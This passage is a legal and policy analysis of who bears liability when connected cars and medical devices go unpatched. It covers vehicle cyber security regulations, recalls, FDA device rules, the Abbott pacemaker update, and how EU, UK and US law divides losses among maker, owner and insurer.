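UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cyber security, and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The European Union has applied both to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024, and Japan has adopted them too. A carmaker that does not comply cannot get approval to sell the car.

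Regulation 155 requires the maker to run a cyber security management system. The maker has to identify risks to each type of car, test its protections, watch for attacks and new vulnerabilities after sale, and respond within a reasonable time to those that need it. It must report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't set a number of days for a patch, so a maker and a regulator can disagree about what is reasonable.

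The regulation requires the system to cover the phase after production ends, which lasts until no car of that type is still in operation. On its face, this is more demanding than the five-year minimum in the Cyber Resilience Act, which does not apply to cars that need type approval. In practice, a maker may respond to a flaw in a 20-year-old car by switching off its internet connection, because the regulation requires the maker to reduce the risk but does not always require a patch.

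Regulation 156 covers how the update reaches the car. Before a remote update, the manufacturer must tell the user what it is for, what will change, roughly how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during it. The car must have enough power to finish the update. If the update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must prevent installation while driving if it could be dangerous. Afterwards, the user must be told whether the update worked.

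These rules make it harder for an owner to justify refusing an update for fear that it might leave the car unusable. But if the maker's notice described a fix for the steering connection as a "performance improvement", it did not properly explain the update's purpose, and the owner has a better excuse for putting it off. Neither regulation obliges the owner to install an update or gives an injured person a separate right to compensation. A court would use a breach as evidence under its own country's liability rules.

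Regulation 155 also does little to address companies that run cars for others. According to a British presentation to a UN working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), the regulation requires carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers but does not define how they should manage risks from operators, who are their customers. Operators of automated cars will be able to end automated driving remotely, so an attacker who breaks into an operator's computers could send commands to a car whose own software is fully up to date. Patching a robotaxi may therefore not be enough to protect it. Britain proposed that makers identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.

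### Recalls by remote update

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the government and owners and fix the defect for free. This duty generally covers cars up to 15 years after their first sale, and it applies to software as well as parts. In 2016 guidance, the federal safety agency, NHTSA, took the view that a software vulnerability can be a safety defect even if nobody has exploited it yet. A regulator can therefore act before a crash, even though the owners in *Cahen* could not get damages for harm that had not happened.

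The law calls such a correction a recall even if the car never has to go to a dealer. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive while they use Autopilot, its driver assistance system. It sent the new software over the internet. In 2015, after researchers hacked a Jeep, Fiat Chrysler mailed USB sticks to many owners, who had to install the update themselves or take the car to a dealer.

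A software update may not remove the danger. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's recall had worked, after further crashes involving cars that had received the update. The agency noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. A maker that leaves a safety fix optional when it could have required it will have trouble blaming an owner who declines or reverses it.

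Driverless taxi companies do not need to persuade anyone to install a fix, because they run the cars and control their software. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 of its cars because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. It had already updated the whole fleet months earlier.

Federal law does not generally require private owners to have recalled cars repaired. But since 2016, rental companies with 35 or more rental vehicles have had to keep recalled cars off the road until they are repaired. This is a useful precedent for unpatched self-driving cars because it puts the strict duty on businesses that can track their vehicles and leaves private owners to the ordinary law of negligence.

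A recall also avoids most of the difficulties with the British term "safety-critical". Once a maker or regulator declares a safety defect, the owner receives a formal notice describing the danger and the free remedy. An insurer would find it much easier to prove that the owner should have understood such a notice than one that promised "bug fixes and improvements". Britain could make section 4 clearer by tying it to such recall notices.

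### Warranty terms

Some carmakers use the warranty to press owners to install updates. Tesla's American warranty for new cars, for example, has excluded damage caused by not installing a software update after being notified that it is available. If a battery fails because the owner refused an update that would have protected it, Tesla can decline to pay for the repair.

A warranty term that lets the maker refuse repairs when the car's software is out of date is fair if the missing update caused the damage and the owner could have installed it. It would be much less fair if the maker used it to refuse an unrelated repair, such as a broken door handle. The term also does not bind an injured pedestrian, who never agreed to the warranty.

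American warranty law also limits these terms. Under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975, a maker generally cannot make a consumer warranty depend on the buyer using a particular branded product or service unless it supplies that product or service free. A requirement to install free updates should pass this test. A maker that required owners to keep paying for a software subscription to keep the basic warranty would have a much weaker case.

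A warranty term may still matter in an injury claim because it helps show that the owner knew updates were important. It is weak evidence that the owner knew a particular update was needed for safety, since the same term covers both new touchscreen games and steering fixes. A specific warning on the day would be much stronger evidence.

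## Applying the special rules for medical devices

A car owner can usually install an update by pressing a button and leaving the car parked overnight. A hospital often has to wait for the maker to test the fix, and then for a time when no patient needs the device. A patient with a pacemaker has to visit a clinic for an update. The maker, the hospital or the patient can delay a patch, so a court has to find out who caused the delay before it can blame anyone.

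### Why a hospital cannot simply patch

Many scanners, monitors and pumps run on general-purpose software such as Windows. When Microsoft releases a patch, a hospital can install it on its office computers the same night. On a scanner, the same patch might interfere with the program that controls the radiation dose. The maker therefore has to validate the patch first by testing it on that model and confirming that the device still works. The hospital's engineers then have to find all the affected devices, take each one out of use, install the patch and check the result.

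Suppose a hospital owns 400 infusion pumps, and patients need up to 360 of them at a time. Engineers can take only 40 pumps out of service each day, so patching them all takes at least ten working days. Taking more out of service would speed up the work, but some patients would then wait for their drugs. The burden in the Hand formula therefore includes harm to patients, whereas the delivery company's burden in the earlier example was only financial.

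Waiting to patch is also dangerous because one compromised device can disrupt others on a hospital's network, as auditors at GAO, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, illustrate. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported. The trusts could have patched their ordinary computers, but they depended on the supplier to patch some medical equipment. A fair assessment of a hospital's conduct has to consider its ordinary computers separately from equipment that only the supplier could patch.

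### What section 524B requires of makers

The main American law on patching medical devices is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) web page *Cybersecurity*. The section covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, counts a device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the maker never meant it to go online.

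The U.S. Code requires the maker to submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale "in a reasonable time." The maker must also make patches available for known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but less urgent, on a regular cycle that it has to justify. For critical vulnerabilities that could cause "uncontrolled risks," it must make a patch available as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The FDA uses "uncontrolled risk" to mean a risk of harm to patients that existing safeguards do not reduce to an acceptable level.

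The section sets no number of days. The FDA guidance makes risk one of the main factors in the length of the regular update cycle, so a surgical robot would normally need more frequent updates than a connected thermometer. But the maker has to consider that an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other devices on the network. Older FDA guidance, from 2016, comes closest to setting a deadline. Under it, the agency does not intend to insist on a formal report of the correction if the maker tells customers about an uncontrolled risk within 30 days, fixes it within 60, and belongs to a group that shares information about threats, provided nobody has been seriously hurt. A claimant could cite the 60 days as evidence of what the regulator considers prompt, though they are a condition for avoiding the report and do not define careful conduct.

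These duties arise when a maker applies for permission to sell a device or to make a change that needs permission. A pump that the FDA cleared in 2019 is therefore outside section 524B until its maker files such an application. The FDA can still regulate the safety of older devices, including their cybersecurity, because the statutory notes in the U.S. Code preserve its existing authority.

The guidance is not binding, but makers have a strong reason to follow it because the FDA can refuse to authorise a device whose security it finds inadequate. The February 2026 revision of the guidance made only minor changes to fit new quality rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

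### Which fixes need a new review

Most patches do not need FDA approval, although makers sometimes tell hospitals that a patch is late for that reason. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, a 2019 viewpoint article, points out that the FDA has repeatedly described security updates as routine and not often subject to additional review. Under the agency's guidance on software changes, a change made only to strengthen security, with no other effect on the device, generally needs no new application.

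Larger changes to a device may need FDA review. Current FDA guidance gives examples such as new authentication or encryption methods, new ways of connecting, and changes to the update mechanism. A maker that blames a six-month delay on the regulator should therefore have to show what its patch changed and when it applied for review. Even a good explanation would not excuse failing to warn hospitals in the meantime, since they could have isolated the device.

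### What remains for the hospital

Section 524B requires the maker to provide a patch but does not require anyone to install it. The FDA calls cybersecurity a responsibility that makers share with hospitals, clinicians and patients. It also recommends that makers test whether users can perform any security task the makers pass to them. If a pump's manual tells nurses to configure a firewall, the hospital can fairly argue that the maker assigned the task to the wrong people.

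The security rule of the health-privacy law HIPAA separately requires American hospitals to assess the risks to electronic patient information and reduce them to a reasonable level. The long-standing rule sets no fixed patching deadline, and it covers a pump only if the pump stores or sends patient information. In January 2025 the US health department proposed deadlines of 15 days for critical risks and 30 days for high ones, with exceptions such as when no patch exists yet. Such deadlines bind hospitals only if a final rule adopts them.

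The 15-day limit would be tight for the hospital with 400 pumps, because installation would take ten working days and leave almost no time for testing. It could protect patients sooner by moving the pumps to a separate network on the first day. HIPAA does not let patients sue for a breach, but in many states a patient can cite the rule as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

### Abbott's pacemaker update

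In 2017, patients themselves had to decide whether to get a security update for their pacemakers. The year before, the investment firm Muddy Waters, which was betting that St. Jude Medical's share price would fall, had published research by the security company MedSec on flaws in St. Jude's heart devices. Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017 and released an update for its pacemakers that August (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*). The recall covered 465,000 patients in the United States. Worldwide, the flaws affected about three-quarters of a million pacemakers, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*.

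An attacker close to the patient could get round the pacemaker's identity check and send it commands, or keep waking its radio until the battery ran down. The attack required a high level of skill. Researchers had demonstrated it publicly, but no attack code was in circulation, according to the US government security advisory *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (CISA, 2017).

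A doctor or technician installed the update by holding a wand over the patient's chest for about three minutes, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats per minute. Abbott warned that the update could erase settings or, at worst, disable the pacemaker completely. Based on earlier updates, it estimated the rate of each malfunction at well below 1 per cent. Patients whose hearts depended on the pacemaker were to have the update where temporary pacing equipment and a replacement device were available.

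The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the FDA advised doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next regular visit and decide whether it suited that patient. Neither the FDA nor Abbott recommended removing pacemakers as a precaution. CISA relayed advice to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, how old it was and what the patient preferred.

Doctors disagreed about what to recommend. Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2017, found that heart specialists at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell and Hartford Hospital were not recommending the update. A cardiologist in Louisville said he would discuss it only if patients asked. By then the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none involving serious harm. Suzanne Schwartz, an FDA official, said the agency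 could not make patients accept the update. But she called the vulnerabilities an "unacceptable" risk and cautioned doctors against assuming that hacking was too unlikely to matter.

Two years later there was much better evidence about the update's risk. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported complications in 0.032 per cent of more than 406,000 updates to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. For pacemakers alone, the rate was 0.050 per cent, or 1 in 2,000.

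| Complication | Share of all updates | Approximate number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort from backup pacing | 0.020% | 81 |
| Minor harm, such as dizziness | 0.007% | 28 |
| Further surgery | 0.004% | 16 |
| Major harm, such as fainting | 0.0002% | 1 |

Even so, only about a quarter of Abbott's active devices had received the update by September 2019. An earlier patch, for the bedside unit that relays data from the implant to the clinic, reached more than 80 per cent of actively monitored patients within two months, according to Saxon in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices*. Saxon chaired Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity. The bedside patch arrived remotely and carried no risk to the heart, while the pacemaker update needed a clinic visit, a willing patient and a doctor who thought it worthwhile. The low uptake is therefore poor evidence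 that patients were careless.

### Can a patient who declines be at fault?

A hacked pacemaker mainly endangers the patient. A patient's refusal of a security patch therefore matters mostly as contributory fault, which Abbott could raise if an attacker used the flaw to injure that patient.

The Hand formula does little to help Abbott. Suppose further surgery costs a patient $50,000 in money and suffering. At a rate of 0.004 per cent, the update's expected cost from surgery alone is $2. If a successful attack would cost the patient $1 million, the update is worth that risk only if it lowers the chance of a successful attack by more than 1 in 500,000. The head of heart-rhythm care at Hartford Hospital put a patient's chance of being hacked at one in a billion. Although he had not measured this, no attacks were known, so a court would struggle to find that the true chance was high enough to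 make refusing the update careless.

What the patient knew at the time also matters. In October 2017 a patient had only Abbott's assurance that malfunctions were rare, and several respected hospitals thought the update was not worth the risk. By late 2019 Abbott had published its results and, with the FDA, still recommended the update for all eligible patients. A refusal after that is harder to defend on medical grounds, though someone who depends on the pacemaker for every heartbeat still has more to lose from a failed update. If working attack code began to circulate, the case for updating could quickly become stronger.

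Courts face a similar problem when an injured person refuses an operation that might have limited the injury. They generally ask whether the refusal was reasonable given the risks, and they are reluctant to penalise someone for declining surgery. A three-minute update is much less invasive than surgery, but it temporarily changes how a device supports the heart, so it is closer to a medical procedure than to an update for a robot mower.

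Most patients will also have followed their doctor's advice. The University of Kansas Health System quotes its cardiologist as saying, "We do not encourage our patients to add the security patch." A patient who accepts such advice has acted carefully, even if the advice is wrong. If the doctor never mentioned the update, the patient had no decision to make, and any complaint should be against the doctor. *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?* (Zeitler and Kramer, 2021) notes that patients differ in how much they need or want to know about these risks, and suggests ways to explain them before the implant and at later visits. A doctor may reasonably keep the explanation short, but it is hard to justify waiting for patients to ask about an update they may never have heard of.

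The bedside unit is a better example of possible fault by patients, because owners only had to keep it plugged in and connected to receive its patch. Someone who disconnected it for a year after a clear warning, without a medical or practical reason, might deserve a reduced award if the patch would have stopped the attack.

The insulin pumps that Medtronic recalled in 2019 are a harder case. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) recounts that an outsider could change the dose and no update could fix the flaw, so the FDA told patients to keep the pumps within their control while they waited for replacements. Some people with diabetes had sought out old Medtronic pumps because the same weakness let them connect home-made software that adjusted their insulin automatically. Keeping a pump for this purpose meant knowingly accepting the danger, but better control of blood sugar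 is a medical benefit, and a court should weigh it against the small chance of an attack before reducing anyone's compensation.

### The European rules

In the EU, medical devices fall under the Medical Devices Regulation, not the Cyber Resilience Act. *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026) observes that the regulation has applied since May 2021 and made surveillance of devices after sale more rigorous. Makers must develop software to the state of the art, including its information security, and specify the minimum hardware, network and security measures the device needs. They must also keep collecting evidence of problems after sale and correct the risks they find. If a patch is needed to prevent a serious incident, the maker must report it to the authorities and explain it to users in a field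 safety notice.

The regulation sets neither a minimum support period nor a deadline for a patch, so a claimant has less to cite on both points than in a claim over a robot mower under the Cyber Resilience Act. A patch can also reach some countries later than others. Abbott told doctors in its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2017), posted on the Dutch health regulator's website, that it would launch the pacemaker update after local regulatory approval. Until then, Dutch patients could not get the existing update, and neither they nor their clinics were to blame for the delay.

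European hospitals have their own duties under the EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law for important services. It requires larger healthcare providers to manage vulnerabilities in their systems but, again, sets no fixed number of days for doing so.

EU product liability law gives strong protection to people with implants. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pacemakers and defibrillators made by Boston Scientific. The company had warned doctors that a component in some pacemakers might fail early, and German health insurers wanted it to pay for replacement operations. The court held that patients can expect an especially high level of safety from devices their lives depend on. If devices in a group have a potential defect, each one can count as defective without proof that it has the fault. The maker was liable for the cost of any operation needed to remove the danger.

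By that reasoning, a court could find a pacemaker with a serious vulnerability defective before anyone had attacked it, whereas the American car owners in *Cahen* lost because no attack had happened. But the compensation would depend on what was necessary to remove the danger. The Boston Scientific defibrillators had a faulty magnetic switch that doctors could turn off, and the court left German judges to decide whether turning it off was enough. If a free update removes the danger, as Abbott's was meant to, a patient could hardly claim the cost of an operation to replace the pacemaker.

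### Legacy devices

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the FDA and the European Commission, published guidance in 2023 that defines legacy devices as those that cannot reasonably be protected against current cybersecurity threats. A device of any age can meet this definition. A three-year-old monitor may run on software that its supplier has abandoned, while a ten-year-old scanner may still receive patches.

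The guidance divides a device's life into development, support, limited support and end of support. During limited support, the maker has stopped selling the device and may no longer be able to patch all of it. At the end of support, responsibility for security passes mainly to the hospital, which is supposed to get enough notice to budget for a replacement. The current FDA guidance also recommends that makers arrange the transfer in advance and tell users to expect the risk to grow over time.

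Published figures only roughly indicate the size of the problem. *Why many existing medical devices fall short*, in Today's Medical Developments, cites a security firm's finding that 53 per cent of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. That figure is often used to show how common legacy devices are, but it covers many kinds of device, and a device with a critical vulnerability may only need an available patch.

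Hospitals can often make a legacy device safer without a patch. Menon reviewed all 18 cybersecurity warnings that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025, none of which involved a reported injury. Besides patches, the FDA's advice included isolating infusion pumps from the internet, putting patient monitors on a separate network, and turning off the radio in heart devices that could not be updated. A hospital that does none of these things after support ends will struggle to argue that replacement was too expensive. Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, a group that helps health organisations share information about threats, told HealthTech (2026) that hospitals should include cybersecurity in their replacement planning.

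Isolating a device from the network can harm patients if doctors need its data. A monitor that no longer sends alarms to the nurses' station may be safe from attackers but more dangerous for the patient. The hospital therefore has to choose security measures that keep the device clinically useful, and it may reasonably run an old scanner for another year if the alternative is having no scanner.

The handover from maker to hospital should not determine what an injured patient can claim, because the patient did not agree to it and probably did not know that support had ended. The maker may still be liable for a flaw that was there from the start, and the hospital may be liable for ignoring the end-of-support notice.

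### Suing in the United States

Americans with implants face an obstacle to state-law claims that other owners do not. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars such claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review if the claims would add to the federal requirements or differ from them. Pacemakers normally go through that review. Most other devices reach the market by a quicker route, which compares them with a device already on sale. The court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) allowed more state-law claims over those devices.

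A patient can still sue over a state-law duty that matches a federal one, so section 524B could help patients even though it does not mention compensation. If a maker failed to make a critical patch available, the patient could argue that state negligence law required only what federal law already did. The argument would not work for a pacemaker too old for section 524B to cover.

The best-known American disputes so far have not settled who pays an injured patient. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies instruments with inadequate security. The FDA had warned in June 2022 that a vulnerability in some Illumina instruments could affect patients' results and expose customers' networks. The claim was under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money by deception. The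 government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the instruments. Illumina did not admit liability, and the settlement compensated the government, not patients.

The Springhill case did concern an injured patient. Teiranni Kidd gave birth at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, in July 2019, when ransomware had disabled many of the hospital's systems. Her daughter was born with the umbilical cord around her neck, suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. Kidd alleged that the attack had cut off the displays at the nurses' station where staff normally monitored fetal heart rates, and that nobody had told her about the attack. The hospital denied wrongdoing.

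Kidd had to show that working displays would have led doctors to deliver the baby sooner and prevented the injury. That kind of causal link was missing in the Düsseldorf case. Her claim centred on how the hospital cared for her during the attack and what it told her. Neither her suit nor the Illumina settlement established who should have patched a vulnerable device, or how a maker and a hospital should share the loss when both were slow.

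## Dividing the loss among maker, owner and insurer

When a maker and an owner are both at fault, a court has to decide how much each pays, and their insurers may then shift part of the loss again. The same accident can cost the owner little in one country and a ruinous amount in another.

Suppose the maker of a privately owned self-driving car releases an update on 1 March to fix a coding error that ordinary testing would have caught. The owner dismisses the on-screen safety warning until 1 June, when an attacker who is never found uses the flaw to drive the car into a bystander and then a wall. The bystander's injuries cost 200,000 and the owner's cost 40,000, in euros, pounds or dollars depending on which law applies.

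The calculations rest on three assumptions: a court assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the maker, 60 per cent to the owner and none to the attacker; it finds that the update would have stopped the attack; and the maker is liable for a defect and has no defence. A real court could disagree with any of these.

### The EU directive

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, the bystander can claim the full €200,000 from the maker, because the owner's neglect counts as the act of a third party. The owner's claim falls by 60 per cent, from €40,000 to €16,000. The maker therefore pays €216,000 at first, and the owner bears the other €24,000.

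The maker will then want the owner to repay 60 per cent of the bystander's compensation, which is €120,000. If it succeeds, the maker bears €96,000 of the total loss and the owner's side bears €144,000. The owner's compulsory motor insurance would normally cover the €120,000.

The bystander may prefer to claim first from the motor insurer. If that insurer pays the €200,000, it can seek €80,000 from the maker. Article 5 of the directive lets an insurer that has taken over an injured person's rights bring that person's claim. National recourse rules should limit the insurer to the maker's share, because it is paying on behalf of an owner who was 60 per cent at fault, although Article 5 read alone might allow it to demand the full €200,000.

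### How a missed update reduces the owner's claim

Under Article 13(2) of the directive, a maker's liability "may be reduced or disallowed" if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who "negligently failed to install updates or upgrades provided by the economic operator", meaning a maker, importer or other business in the supply chain.

An injured owner can use the recital's wording to resist a reduction in compensation. The failure to install the update has to be negligent, so an owner who was in hospital when the warning appeared should face no reduction. The maker or another supplier must also have provided the update, and an owner can argue that a patch available only to paying subscribers does not meet that condition.

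The update must also be one that would have "mitigated or avoided" the damage. Suppose it would not have prevented the crash but would have slowed the car, cutting the owner's loss from €40,000 to €10,000. A court could then apply the 60 per cent reduction only to the extra €30,000, so the owner would receive €22,000 instead of €16,000.

A reduction is possible but not automatic, and national law determines its size. "Disallowed" means a court could refuse the claim altogether, for instance if an owner knew attackers were taking over the same model but still let the car drive itself.

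The owner's failure to install the update costs them €24,000 of their own compensation and exposes them, or their insurer, to the €120,000 recourse claim. The bystander, who had no say in the update, loses nothing through that failure and can sue a second person.

### What national recourse rules decide

National law decides whether the maker can recover that €120,000 from the owner, because the directive does not give the maker this claim. Article 14 provides for recourse only between economic operators, and a private owner is not one. Article 13 leaves national rules on contribution and recourse in place.

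Countries also decide how to measure the shares. If a country divides the loss equally between the people liable, the maker recovers €100,000 instead of €120,000. If it compares only carelessness, and the maker is strictly liable despite having tested its software properly, a court might charge the whole €200,000 to the owner. That would be harsh, because it would undo the maker's strict liability as soon as the victim had been paid. A court that also considers how much each party contributed to the danger can leave part of the loss with the maker even if the maker was not careless.

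If the flaw was in software that the carmaker bought from another company, the carmaker can normally also claim from that supplier. But under Article 12, it loses this right if the supplier was a small or very small business when it put the software on the market and the carmaker had agreed in the contract not to claim. The bystander still collects €200,000 from the carmaker. The waiver lets a small software firm sell to a large manufacturer without risking bankruptcy over one accident.

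### Why the maker cannot contract out

A maker might try to avoid liability through a clause in the terms the owner accepts on the car's screen, such as "we are not liable if you fail to install an update within 30 days". Under Article 15, such a clause has no effect against an injured person. The article also prevents national law from limiting the maker's liability, and recital 56 specifically rules out financial ceilings.

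Without Article 15, the clause would replace a court's judgment about the owner's conduct with a deadline the maker chose. An owner who missed the deadline by a day because of a failed download would get nothing, while under Article 13(2) a court might not reduce the claim at all. Buyers rarely read these terms and cannot negotiate them, so most makers would have good reason to add such a clause.

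The maker can still use the clause as evidence that it warned the owner, which may support a reduction under Article 13(2). Article 15 protects only the injured person, so it does not appear to prevent a maker from requiring a taxi company to reimburse it for what it pays to bystanders. Two businesses can negotiate and insure that risk, but the same term in a contract with a private buyer could well fail under consumer law on unfair terms.

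### The UK car statute

In Britain the owner's motor insurer pays first. If a court accepts that the hacked car was driving itself, the insurer owes the bystander £200,000 under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. The insurer also owes the owner £16,000, after the reduction for contributory fault, unless the policy excludes accidents caused by missed safety-critical updates. If it does, the owner can still claim the £16,000 from the maker.

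An insurer without such an exclusion might rely on section 3, under which it owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was "wholly due" to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself when this was not appropriate. The argument should fail here, because the maker was 40 per cent at fault.

Once a judgment or an enforceable agreement has fixed the bystander's compensation, section 5 lets the insurer claim from anyone else who was liable to the bystander, to the same extent as the bystander could have. The maker was liable for the whole £200,000, so the insurer can claim all of it from the maker. The maker can then seek a £120,000 contribution from the owner under general English law. If the motor policy covers that contribution, the insurer must pay it, but may recover it from the owner if the policy has a recovery term for missed updates.

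| Policy and maker | Maker bears | Insurer bears | Owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update terms, solvent maker | £96,000 | £120,000 | £24,000 |
| Full exclusion and recovery, solvent maker | £96,000 | £0 | £144,000 |
| No update terms, bankrupt maker | £0 | £216,000 | £24,000 |
| Full exclusion and recovery, bankrupt maker | £0 | £0 | £240,000 |

The last row holds only if the owner can pay. The insurer bears whatever it cannot collect from the owner, and the bystander keeps the £200,000 either way.

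Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead*, a law firm's commentary on the Act, says that makers will face insurers with more money and experience than an injured consumer. But an insurer that loses may have to pay the maker's legal costs, whereas English rules generally protect individual injury claimants from having to do so. The firm also warns that makers may not hear of an accident until the insurer has settled the claim. This delay is dangerous when the accident involves a security flaw, because other cars remain open to the same attack.

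### Comparative fault in the United States

American states differ most over the owner's claim. Under pure comparative fault, which California and New York use, the owner recovers $16,000 despite being mostly to blame. Most states use a modified form that bars a claimant whose share of the fault is too large. An owner who is 60 per cent at fault recovers nothing in any of these states. The maker's final loss then falls from $96,000 to $80,000, and the owner's side bears $160,000.

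Under modified comparative fault, a small difference in fault can decide whether an owner recovers anything. Some states bar a claimant who is 50 per cent at fault, while others bar only a claimant who is more than 50 per cent at fault. In the second group, an owner with a $40,000 loss recovers $20,000 if 50 per cent at fault and nothing if 51 per cent at fault. This is a poor feature of the rule, because no jury can measure blame for an ignored update to within one percentage point. States also differ on how far a claimant's carelessness reduces a strict product liability claim.

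The bar does not affect the bystander, who was not at fault. The bystander's recovery depends on whether the state has kept joint and several liability, which many states have limited or abolished. If it has, the bystander can collect the full $200,000 from the maker. If each defendant pays only its own share, the maker owes $80,000 and the owner $120,000. An owner with $50,000 of insurance and no savings would then leave the bystander $70,000 short.

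In some states a jury can also assign a share of the fault to an attacker nobody has found. Suppose it assigns 50 per cent to the attacker, 20 per cent to the maker and 30 per cent to the owner. If each pays only its own share, the bystander can claim $40,000 from the maker and $60,000 from the owner, and loses the other $100,000. Article 13(1) of the EU directive prevents this result in a claim against the maker. Reducing the maker's share because of an attacker removes much of the maker's reason to supply patches.

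### The result for each kind of lapse

The table below keeps the same injuries but changes why the car was unpatched. Every fault share is an assumption. The last two columns show the final loss under the EU directive or pure comparative fault if recourse follows those shares. They treat the owner and the owner's motor insurer as one party.

| Kind of lapse | Assumed fault, maker / owner | Owner gets from maker, EU or pure US rule | Owner gets from maker, modified US rule | Owner gets from UK insurer, strictest policy | Maker bears | Owner and motor insurer bear |
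|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker wrote no fix | 100 / 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 | 0 |
| Fix did not reach the car | 100 / 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 | 0 |
| Owner did not install the fix | 40 / 60 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 96,000 | 144,000 |
| Maker withheld the fix after a subscription ended | 80 / 20 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 or 0 | 192,000 | 48,000 |
| Support had ended, maker still trading | 50 / 50 | 20,000 | 20,000 or 0 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
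| Maker had closed | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 240,000 |

If the fix had not reached the car because the maker was sensibly releasing it in stages, perhaps nobody was careless after the flaw was discovered. The maker would then pay only if it had been careless earlier or if the law holds it strictly liable for the flaw.

The figures for an owner who did not install the fix are the least certain in Europe. If the maker proves that the defect arose after the sale and that installation was beyond its control, it pays nothing instead of €96,000, and the owner's side bears the whole €240,000. This defence would save the maker more than any likely argument over percentages.

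When a subscription has ended, the outcome under British law depends on whether not paying for an update counts as failing to install it. An insurer would argue that it does if the owner knew the update was safety-critical and could easily afford it. The owner would reply that there was nothing to install without a new contract.

When support has ended, the British exclusion should not apply, because there is no update to install. Insurers cannot exclude these cases with another clause, since section 2 of the Act allows no limits on this liability except those in section 4. They can charge more to insure an unsupported car or decline to insure it.

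If the maker has closed, its 50 per cent share of the fault doesn't affect who pays unless an importer or another supplier is liable in its place. The bystander then depends on the owner's insurance. The owner needs separate accident cover, except in Britain, where the motor insurer still pays part of the owner's loss.

### Cyber insurance that shrinks with time

Motor insurance is compulsory and protects the bystander. Cyber insurance is usually voluntary, and businesses buy it mainly for their own losses and for claims about data. Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Version 2.2* (2022), a British policy form, excludes any claim arising from bodily injury or property damage. A taxi company could not use this policy to compensate the bystander. If its general liability policy excludes cyberattacks, its motor policy may be its only cover for such an injury.

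The form still shows how an insurer prices slow patching. It defines a "neglected software exploit" as one where the policyholder has not applied an available patch, fix or other mitigation for a flaw listed in a public US vulnerability database, or where the vendor no longer supports the product. The policyholder's share of the loss then depends on how long the neglect has lasted, in five bands: up to 45 days, 46 to 90, 91 to 180, 181 to 365, and longer.

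In an earlier product summary, Chubb (2021) called the first 45 days a grace period and explained that even well-run organisations may need time to test a patch. According to its web page *Systemic Cyber Risk*, Chubb adds the terms for policyholders with weak patching practices, so not every customer has them.

Chubb's standard form leaves the percentages blank for Chubb to agree with each customer. Envista Forensics, which investigates insurance claims, gives illustrative figures without naming an insurer. Suppose the taxi company ran the hacked car and also lost 100,000 in income because the attacker used an unpatched flaw to disable its booking system. If the reductions apply to each loss, the insurer would pay as follows, before any excess.

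| Days unpatched | Envista's illustration | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45 | Full cover | 100,000 |
| 46–90 | Cover reduced by half | 50,000 |
| 91–180 | Sometimes a quarter of the original | 25,000 |
| More than 180 | Most of the risk returns to the policyholder | Much less |

1 June is 92 days after 1 March, so a company as slow as the owner in the example would have fallen into the third band by two days and lost another 25,000 of cover.

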